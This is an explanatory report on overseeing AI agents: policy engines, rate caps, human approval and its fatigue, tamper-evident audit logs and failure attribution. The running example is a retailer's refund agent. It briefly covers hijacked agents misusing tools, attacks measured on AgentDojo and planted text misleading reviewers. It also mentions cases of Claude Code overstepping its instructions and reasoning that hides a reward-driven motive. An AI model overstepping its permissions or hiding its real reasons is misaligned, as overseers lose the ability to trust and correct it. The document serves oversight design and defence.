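27 × €180 = €4,860, which is within the cap

28 × €180 = €5,040, which is over it

The engine allows 27 refunds and stops the 28th, about three and a half minutes into the mistake. The retailer loses 91% less than it did.

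The running total has to be part of the shared state. If each complaint has its own conversation, each path contains only one refund, and a rule that checks only the path would never detect anything unusual. If the total resets on the hour and the mistake runs from 9:40 to 10:20, the engine allows 27 refunds before ten o'clock and another 27 after. Using a total for the past 60 minutes avoids this double allowance.

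The table applies five possible rules to the same mistake.

| Rule | Inputs it needs | Wrong refunds it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Only a registered agent may request refunds | *A* | 312 |
| No refund may exceed €200 | *s* | 312 |
| The agent must look up the order first | *P*, *s* | 312 |
| Refunds for one product may not exceed €5,000 an hour | *s*, *Σ* | 27 |
| The company's recall register must list the recall as live | *s*, *Σ* | 0 |

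Whether an action is allowed can also depend on what the agent has already done in the same task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine from Google for general-purpose assistants, gives the example of a user asking an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A fixed rule must either permit the payment tool, which a hijacked agent could use to steal, or forbid it and make the refund impossible. Sapien instead has a language model write a policy for each request before the agent reads any outside content. For this request, the agent must first list recent transactions. It may then pay only a sender on that list, and only an amount that appears there.

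Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent, then checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for a plain list of permitted tools. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, it ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for the plain list. The Toolathlon attacks used tools that the task needed, as in the retailer's case, so the 65% figure is probably the better guide.

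*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent's record complies with a specification, the record will still comply after any tool call the engine allows. The proof does not show whether the specification is a good one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) replaces the single sequence with a graph of which messages and results led to which actions, across several agents. The retailer could use such a graph to block any payment that traces back to a withdrawn notice.

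### Formats for writing the rules

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a standard file that accompanies each deployed agent and that both people and software can read. It has ten sections:

- the card's version and owner
- the scope of the deployment
- the laws and policies that apply
- controls, which contain the rules
- obligations, such as notifying users
- monitoring
- performance thresholds
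- procedures for changing the card
- links to standards, including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001
- references

Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or require escalation). A rule can also list the evidence behind a decision. Validation software checks that the monitoring section logs this evidence and that the logs are kept at least until the next review. If the retailer's refund rule listed the recall's status as evidence, the card would fail validation unless the agent's log included that status.

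One example card covers a bank's payments agent. The agent may pay up to £2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.70. It must escalate a payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee, and must refuse any payment to a party under sanctions. The three rules that Mavračić prints don't cover a low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee. The full card may cover it elsewhere, but the validator checks format and consistency, so it would not reveal such a gap.

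Mavračić wrote example cards for banking, medical triage and defence, all of which pass the validator, but did not test them on running agents. The proposal also lets an agent read and enforce its own card. Kaptein and colleagues argue that compliance is not guaranteed if an agent can skip the checks, so the retailer should have separate software apply the card.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues argue that a language for rules needs more than "allow" and "deny". Their system, AgenticRei, which they describe in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), has four kinds of rule. For the retailer they could be:

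- Permission: the agent may pay a recall refund.
- Prohibition: the agent may not pay more than €200.
- Obligation: after paying a recall refund, the agent must notify the product-safety team.
- Dispensation, or exemption: the agent need not send this notice for refunds below €20.

Further rules determine which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and the engine blocks any action without a permission. In the paper's example, a payments agent may not make high-value payments without approval from a treasury authority named in the policy. An approved payment must be reported to the US authorities within 15 days, unless the recipient is exempt. The policy sets the threshold for "high-value", so raising it requires a recorded policy change.

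The obligation might have been the retailer's best protection, because the product-safety team would have known that the recall was no longer active. But AgenticRei guarantees only that it issues the obligation. The agent still has to carry it out. AgenticRei tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it.

Joshi and colleagues' prototype takes less than 10 milliseconds per decision on one machine, which would be fast enough for the retailer. They simulated the credential checks and did not measure whether the policies prevent harm.

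### Systems that enforce and monitor

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, combine rule checking with monitoring. Their framework, developed at Barclays and Columbia University, has six components:

- The Agency-Risk Index scores an agent from 0 to 3 on each of 12 capabilities and divides the total by 36. The result places the agent in one of four tiers, and higher tiers get closer oversight.
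- A common event format covers the agent's goals, plans and memory as well as its tool calls.
- Continuous authorisation reconsiders the agent's permissions when its goal or circumstances change.
- A conformance engine follows sequences of events. It can require, for example, that a manager approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds.
- Drift detection compares an agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour under the same goal.
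- Graduated containment has four levels: closer monitoring, a block on new plans, removal of tools, and isolation in a simulated environment.

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios, of which 362 contained no attack. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two set-ups that paired an existing monitoring tool with Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. MI9 stopped only 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete, but the other two stopped 11.6% and 2.0%.

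These figures are weak evidence about real deployments. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and the logs, and a Gemini model judged the results. MI9 also received information about the agents' goals and reasoning that the other set-ups lacked, which probably explains part of its lead. The gap between detecting and stopping still matters, because a retailer that detected all 312 refunds but stopped only 58% of them would lose about €23,700.

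*AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sends every action that reaches outside the system through a single gateway and blocks all other routes out. The gateway checks each request against lists of permitted actions and rate limits, then logs the request and the response. A separate monitor, running a different model from the agent's, reviews the agent's planned actions. Another component scores the alerts and can quarantine the agent.

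Huang and colleagues match these parts to the four functions of the AI RMF, so a company can find some software for each function. They have released a basic open-source version but report no measurements, not even for what they call a "millisecond kill-switch". The rate limit is the most promising part for the retailer. The second model might also read the recall notice correctly, though nobody has tested how often it would disagree with the first.

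### Deciding where each requirement belongs

All of these systems need rules. Koch's method, used earlier in this report to turn a framework's goal into a seven-part control, is also used to determine where each control belongs. Its five steps are to find the goal, rewrite it as a control, judge whether software can enforce it at runtime, assign it to a layer, and name the evidence and the owner. The layers are objectives, design, runtime and assurance (checking afterwards). Unclear or high-impact cases go to a person.

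The AI RMF recommends that a system fail safely when it goes beyond the limits of its knowledge. For the retailer, this means the agent should stop paying refunds when it can no longer tell whether they are due. This goal would work poorly in the third step because software cannot observe that the agent has misunderstood a notice. The retailer needs a measurable rule instead, such as the cap of €5,000 an hour for one product.

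The cap meets Koch's criteria well. The engine can calculate the total before each payment, the rule is clear-cut and needs no judgement, and the log can show exactly why the engine held a refund. The retailer might not get its money back, so waiting for a later review would be risky. The rest of the goal goes to other layers:

| Layer | What the retailer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Decides how much it can afford to lose on one product before someone looks, and makes the head of refunds responsible | Approved policy |
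| Design | Gives the agent a recall register with a clear status field, so that it need not interpret notices | Record of the system's set-up |
| Runtime | Holds refunds that would exceed the cap | Log of totals and decisions |
| Person | Decides whether the recall is genuine and whether to raise the cap | Recorded decision |
| Assurance | Checks a sample of recall refunds every month | Review report |

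The cap covers only part of the original goal. If the agent misread a notice about a product that few people buy, it might pay five wrong refunds, worth €900, and stay well below the cap. Koch warns that a control can narrow a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb, and lists this among the things to check when evaluating one. The monthly check is meant to catch the mistakes that the cap misses.

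Designing an agent with access to fewer tools also reduces the number of runtime rules it needs. An agent that can reach only the refund system needs far fewer rules than one that can also change prices and delete orders. Koch argues that filtering actions at runtime usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools.

### Limits of written rules, and the replies

An engine can only apply the rules it has. A retailer that never thought about cancelled recalls would not have written a rule for them. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, notes that deterministic software may apply a rule the same way every time even if the rule is wrong or incomplete.

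Refusing any action that the rules don't explicitly permit helps with unforeseen kinds of action, but it would not have helped here because the retailer had permitted recall refunds. Limits on total loss are more useful in this case because they work whatever the cause. The retailer could have set its cap for ordinary fraud and still have stopped the agent. *ToolGuardian* also recommends testing rules on scenarios written by other people, since people who write a rule tend to test the cases they already thought of.

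Vague norms are harder to translate into rules. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested how well language models turn employees' requests into access rules. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9% depending on the model, and fell as the wording became more abstract. Mavračić is optimistic that a card can hold even ethical commitments, for example as fairness thresholds. Koch's view that fairness needs human judgement is more convincing, because someone still has to decide what counts as fair before software can check a threshold.

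Better translation can help with norms that are clear but long. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses one model to draft rules from a company's documents and another to check whether they match the intended meaning. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model turns each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. Before the policy takes effect, a person reviews any rule that the checks flag. AAGATE also uses a language model to translate regulations into rules, but Huang and colleagues give no figure for its accuracy. None of these methods can settle a question that the original text left open.

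Critics also say that strict rules block useful work. The best evidence on this comes from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which tested an agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The booking tools would carry out any correctly written request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failures, the booking records ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The researchers added four simple checks that ran before the agent could change anything. One tested whether a booking qualified for cancellation.

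The checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% for an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. A repeat with three times as many trials found almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. So rules can help an agent finish its work, because a forbidden change may cause the task to fail.

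The rules varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked something, while the baggage rule was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. On one task, the agent was blocked repeatedly, never found another way to proceed, and failed all five attempts. The researchers wrote the rules for the same tasks they tested them on, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

Sapien's policies had a smaller drawback. Agents using them completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, sometimes for trivial reasons. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule without enforcing it at first, so that it only flags what it would have blocked. In the retailer's case, a week of this would show how often refunds for genuine recalls exceed €5,000 an hour. If they often do, the engine should send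 the 28th refund to a person instead of refusing it.

The designers disagree about what should happen when the check itself fails. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. Joshi and colleagues block it, and Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. The retailer handles about 167 refunds an hour, so blocking would quickly annoy customers, but letting every refund through would remove the cap when nobody could see the total. Refunds can usually wait, so holding them in a queue seems the sensible choice.

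An agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use. It may have good reasons to read customer records and to send e-mails, but could still send the records to the wrong person. Kaptein and colleagues propose a rule that scores each outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. The rule is crude because the score is the same whether or not the message contains any of that data.

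Sapien can use a language model to check a narrow question about the content, such as whether an e-mail accurately summarises a particular document. The model may be wrong, so these checks can only add restrictions to the fixed rules. The checks also depend on a clear request from the user. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy, which may permit harmful actions.

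The retailer has even less control over how the payment vendor's agent uses its permissions. Kaptein and colleagues' framework covers agents within one organisation. If an outside supplier provides only logs, the retailer can check the supplier's actions only after they happen. If the vendor's agent paid a refund twice, the retailer's engine would have recorded one correct decision, even though two payments totalling €360 had left the account.

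## Human approval and its limits

When a policy engine cannot determine whether a refund is due, it can hold the refund for a person to review. This helps only if the person can find information the engine lacks, has time to do so, and is still attentive by the hundredth request of the day.

### Before, during and after the action

People can approve an agent's actions in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work later. For the retailer, the three options look like this:

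| | Approval before each action | Supervision with power to interrupt | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | One proposed refund, with the amount and the reason | Refunds per minute, running totals and alerts | The full record, including complaints and corrections |
| What they can change | That refund, before any money moves | Everything the agent has not yet done | The rules for next time, and the accounts if the money is recoverable |
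| How long they have | As long as the customer will wait | Minutes, at a cost of €1,404 for each minute of the mistake | Days or weeks |

A product can combine several forms of human control. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. If the agent is buying museum tickets, the user can edit its plan before it starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve or refuse the payment.

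During the mistake, the retailer's agent issued a refund about every six seconds, too fast for a supervisor to judge each one. The supervisor could still notice the total climbing and pause the agent or use an emergency shutdown.

### Choosing which actions to hold

The retailer decides which refunds need approval based only on their value. It could also consider whether anyone can undo the action, whether it involves private data or affects people who never dealt with the agent, and whether the agent has done anything like it before.

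Reversibility probably deserves the most weight in deciding how much review an action needs. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. A request for approval that appears after a payment has been made "records consent too late".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can read files without any check. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to a reviewer.

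Deployers could make approvals rare by reserving them for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and judged only 0.8% irreversible. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic could not see the customers' own systems. Reserving approvals for irreversible actions also would not help the retailer much, since every refund sends money to someone outside the company.

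Suppose the retailer still requires approval only for refunds above €200, which make up 3% of its 4,000 daily refunds. Staff then review 120 a day, which takes two hours at a minute each. They see none of the 312 faulty refunds, which were all for €180.

If the retailer lowers the threshold to €50, 40% of refunds need approval. That is 1,600 a day, or nearly 27 hours of work, so the retailer needs at least four people on eight-hour shifts. All 312 faulty refunds now go to review, but they arrive within the same 40 minutes. If one reviewer is on duty, about 356 requests come in during that time and the reviewer clears 40 of them. The backlog might alert somebody, or it might just make the reviewer rush.

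### Whether reviewers still look

In August 2026, NIST warned that relying too heavily on human approval brings "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compared the problem to an attack on logins in which a criminal triggers one confirmation request after another until the account's owner taps "approve". Users can likewise start approving by reflex when an agent asks too often. Their approval is then poor evidence that they agreed to the action.

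Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

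The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it used the results to justify turning on an automated reviewer by default. Still, boredom would explain the decline over a session, and a clerk approving hundreds of refunds could easily get bored too.

People also change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

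Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, and concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the testers' results also support it. The evidence that monitoring works is weaker. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they caught the mistakes that mattered. In the wider sample of customers' tool calls, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

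Even people who do check can miss a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's program contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five.

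In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often those checks could not have exposed the defect. Some reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. A refund clerk might similarly confirm that the order exists and the amount is right without looking up the recall.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. An obvious failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter group had only six people, so this evidence is tentative.

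Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to a refund desk. The retailer's reviewers would also get 312 chances to notice one mistake, but those chances are not independent. If the notice looks valid to a reviewer the first time, it will probably look valid the next 19 times too. Their chance of catching at least one of the first 20 is therefore probably lower than the roughly 95% they would have with an independent 13.6% chance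 each time.

### Blame without control

Suppose the retailer's clerk approves all 312 refunds. The log shows a named person agreeing to each one, and the retailer and both vendors can cite it. The clerk had a minute for each decision and no say in how the recall notices were written or what the screen showed.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave a name to the problem that the human operator nearest an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the paper's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines blamed human error, and operators did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring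 blockage for weeks.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a case in which a medical chatbot recommends an unsafe medicine and the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch the error.

People seem to feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants with one available response felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but those with two, four or six did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

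The people with one option also made the best decisions, because the system had already removed the wrong ones, so the safest design was the one where the human contributed least. Faas and colleagues argue that such "pseudo-choices" should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. But their two conditions for moral responsibility are a useful test of any approval step: the person must be able to affect the outcome and must understand the situation well enough to do so. It would be fair to blame a clerk who had the recall register open, had enough time and could refuse. If the clerk lacked these, the retailer should look first at whoever designed the job.

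### Asking less often and more usefully

One remedy is to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests, according to Anthropic. They may reject some plans because of taste more than danger, but they are evidently reading them. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested an interface that let users add, delete and rewrite steps before the agent carried them out.

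Human review of agents' plans is still inconsistent. *Waypoint* (2026) reports that participants intervened 99 times over 32 sessions with coding agents, but not once in seven of them. An agent may also depart from its plan. Developers tend to assume that it won't, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

For the retailer, a plan could be "Refund €180 to everyone who bought this product, because it has been recalled." A clerk could spend ten minutes on this decision and call the product-safety team. The agent would not produce such a plan, because it handles each complaint separately. But the policy engine could hold the first recall refund for each product every day and release the rest once a person had confirmed the recall. This rule selects refunds for review by novelty and would have stopped the mistake at the first refund.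 It would take perhaps a few minutes of work a day.

Sampling can catch mistakes that no one has thought to write a rule for. If the retailer sent a random 2% of refunds to a reviewer, that would be 80 on a normal day, which would take under seven hours even at five minutes each. The sample would include about six of the 312 faulty refunds. If the reviewer checked each sampled refund immediately, the first faulty one would turn up after about 50 wrong payments on average, or six and a half minutes. A review the next morning would come after all 312 had been paid.

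Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating roles so that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on how many complaints they close should not approve refunds. They also suggest rotating staff, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the task without AI to keep the skills needed to judge its work. Deployers can also plant known errors among the requests and see whether reviewers catch them. This would show the retailer whether its clerks were still checking requests, but it is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote a position paper and did not test how well these measures work together on agents.

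The separate reviewer can be software. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It caught 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, according to Anthropic's engineers. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Its design would also be a poor fit for the retailer. The automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This makes it harder for the agent, or text planted by an attacker, to mislead the reviewer into a bad decision. But a refund reviewer built the same way would not receive the recall notice.

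### The reduced-supervision paradox

People use agents to avoid watching every step, but the less they watch, the more accountability depends on the software and procedures around the agent. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox. They expect constant approval to produce fatigue and superficial consent, so they want people to concentrate on the moments just before consequential changes and to see the exact effect of each change. For a booking agent, this means showing the customer the itinerary, the final price and the restrictions, because "shall I proceed?" alone gives too little information.

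They also worry that good records can hide a lack of control. If a company logs everything but nobody could have intervened, users are left to prove the error from the log after it is too late to prevent it.

Their evidence is a review of 63 public documents about agents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded how many clearly described each of the following:

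| What the document clearly describes | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action and get a review | 1 |

The low counts partly reflect a strict standard. Another 40 documents mentioned a checkpoint but didn't make clear when it occurred or which actions it covered. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were rich in technical detail, and one person did the main coding with no independent second coder. Researchers also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper. The review therefore shows that public descriptions of agents are vague about who can stop or repair an action, but companies may have controls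 they don't publish.

That vagueness is a problem for a retailer choosing a vendor, because the retailer could easily learn what an agent can do but not when a person can stop it. It is a bigger problem for customers. If the retailer took back a €180 refund that a customer believed was due, the customer would need a reference number for the decision and someone with the power to reconsider it. Only one of the 63 documents clearly described a way to challenge a decision, and it was about contestable AI in general, not agents.

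## Records of what an agent did and tracing a failure to its cause

A customer challenging a refund decision and a manager who must explain 312 wrong payments both depend on what the system recorded at the time. If it saved only order numbers and amounts, the retailer could list the payments but not explain them.

### What a record should contain

The table shows an example audit log for one faulty refund. The scaffolding, the policy engine and the payment service would write the entries, so the support agent could not edit the record of its own actions.

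| Field | Entry for this refund | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Support agent 3.2, with the versions of its model and instructions | Which agent acted? |
| Principal | The retailer, represented by the head of refunds | For whom? Who must answer for it? |
| Authority relied on | A token allowing refunds up to €200 | Was it within the agent's authority? |
| Inputs and their source | The customer's message, order 48213, and the recall notice as it stood at 9:52, marked "cancelled" | Was it within the agent's authority? What happened? |
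| Tool call | Ask the payment agent to pay €180 on order 48213 | What happened? |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 14 of the rules, because €180 is below the limit | Was it within the agent's authority? Who could stop it? |
| Approval | None required | Who could approve it? |
| Outcome | €180 paid at 9:52, marked as wrong the next day, recovery assigned to the head of refunds | What happened? Who must put it right? |

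Most of this record describes an ordinary refund. The agent's mistake was paying when the notice was marked "cancelled", which is visible only in the inputs. The record needs the text the agent received rather than just a link to the notice, since somebody may rewrite the page before anyone investigates.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested how much full records help a language model find the cause of failed runs by teams of agents. The model identified the responsible agent in 62% of cases with full records and 51% with only the agents' outputs. It identified the exact step in 28% of cases with full records and 16% with only the outputs.

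The version of the rules matters because the retailer may have changed them since. In Mavračić's policy cards, any temporary exception to a rule must be recorded with who approved it, why, and when it expires. An investigator could then find out, for example, who suspended a limit for a holiday sale.

The record is weakest on the fifth question because it can show which manager is responsible for the agent but not which company absorbs the €180.

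### Making later changes detectable

The retailer's own staff could edit the log afterwards to hide a mistake, but linked hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short code. With a good function, such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same code. Software links the log's entries by calculating each entry's code from the entry itself and the previous entry's code.

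In a toy version, each entry's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the order number and the amount, and dividing by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code. Its own code is 537, so the calculation for the second entry is 537 × 31 + 48,219 + 180 = 65,046, which leaves a remainder of 241.

| Entry | Original code | Code if someone changes the first amount to €80 |
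|---|---|---|
| Order 48213, €180 | 537 | 437 |
| Order 48219, €180 | 241 | 132 |
| Order 48226, €180 | 45 | 654 |

Suppose an employee changes the first refund to €80. An auditor who recalculates the entry's code gets 437, but the log contains 537. If the employee replaces that code too, the second entry no longer matches, so the employee has to rewrite every later code in the log.

Someone with full control of the log could do that in seconds. The retailer should therefore send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, every few minutes. If the auditor holds 45 and the log now produces 654, someone has changed the log. The auditor's copy also helps reveal when an employee has deleted the last few entries, because the shortened chain would otherwise look valid.

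The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the scaffolding recorded the recall as live because the agent reported it that way, the hashes would preserve the error. The chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

Hashes also do not identify who wrote an entry. A digital signature can, provided nobody has stolen the signing key. Booth and colleagues list non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny what it did, among NIST's open questions about agents. The difficult part is connecting an agent's action to a human authorisation, because the head of refunds would have signed the €200 limit, not the payment for order 48213.

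### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a bad outcome. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where something goes wrong, but an agent can carry on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that stays hidden until later steps fail.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned attribution into a task that researchers could measure. They built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents that had tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible, the step and the reason.

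The experts looked for what Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error. Let τ be the original run, and let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace what agent *i* did at step *t* with a correct action, and let the later steps follow correctly from it. Call the new run τ(i, t). The error is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

If several errors pass this test, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the refund case, the payment would not have happened if the support agent had read the notice correctly or if the payment agent had refused to pay. The support agent's error came first, so the failure traces to that agent under this definition.

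The agent that produces the final output is often not the one that made the decisive error. Among cases where that error was a decision, *CoLFA* (2026) found that a different agent had made it in 65.3% of cases in one dataset and 36.8% in the part of Who&When that uses a hand-built team.

Choosing the earliest decisive error is only one possible convention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes that error from the origin, the earliest point where a run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Suppose a search tool had given the support agent an outdated copy of the notice. The search could be the origin and the agent's failure to check the date could be the decisive error, and an engineer might want to fix both.

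A run can fail without any agent being at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that always attributes failure to an agent would be wrong about all 12.

#### The results in 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to trace failures from logs. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its 14.2% accuracy was only slightly better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, which had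 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell close to zero.

The experts also found the task difficult. They spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of them before discussing the cases. But people can mostly agree on an answer. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators examined each of 486 failures, and at least two agreed on 98.2% of the shorter runs and 91.9% of the coding runs, which averaged 120 steps. The question alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores.

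#### The results in 2026

Accuracy rose considerably in 2026, at least on short logs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had one model turn each log into a graph of which steps influenced which, and another explore the graph while checking it against the log. The method beat the best earlier result on the part of Who&When with algorithm-generated teams. Changing only how the same model received and explored the log raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2%.

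In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When. Every method it compared was still much better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than the step where the agent went wrong.

The highest score comes from Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*. Their software learns from labelled failures by comparing the wording of the faulty step with the other steps in the same run. They tested it on 218 failures that agents had produced on their own and on failures from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed.

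| Test | Failures | Length of run | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural | Up to 130 steps | 14.2% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | Natural | Up to 10 steps | 55.2% |
| Duan and colleagues | Inserted | About 6 steps on average | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural | About 27 steps on average | 27.1% |

The inserted errors are easier partly because there are fewer steps to choose from. They may also stand out from the text around them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help reveal the answer. In another dataset, a simple program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones.

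Nobody planted the retailer's mistake, so 27% is a better guide than 91%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reached a similar 28–31% on another dataset of longer runs, where a plain model judge found the step that caused the failure 2–4% of the time. That is a large improvement, but an investigator who trusted the software would still be misled in about seven cases out of ten.

Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods were unreliable on any single run, but across many runs they correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. This could help a company decide which agent to improve first. It would help the retailer less, because its 312 logs are nearly identical and the software might make the same mistake on all of them.

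Searching for unusual behaviour has a similar limitation. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses successful runs to learn what is normal, then directs the investigator to steps that look different. Its scores measure how unusual a step is, not whether it caused the failure, so they may miss a failure that resembles normal behaviour, such as the retailer's faulty refunds, each of which looks just like a proper recall refund.

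### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the scaffolding can save it. This reasoning may not reveal why the agent acted, even though it is the only part of the record that gives a reason. For order 48213, the support agent might have written, "This product is under recall, so the refund is due." An agent that honestly misread the notice would write that, and so might an agent that issued the refund because its training had rewarded it for closing complaints and a refund was the easiest way to close one.

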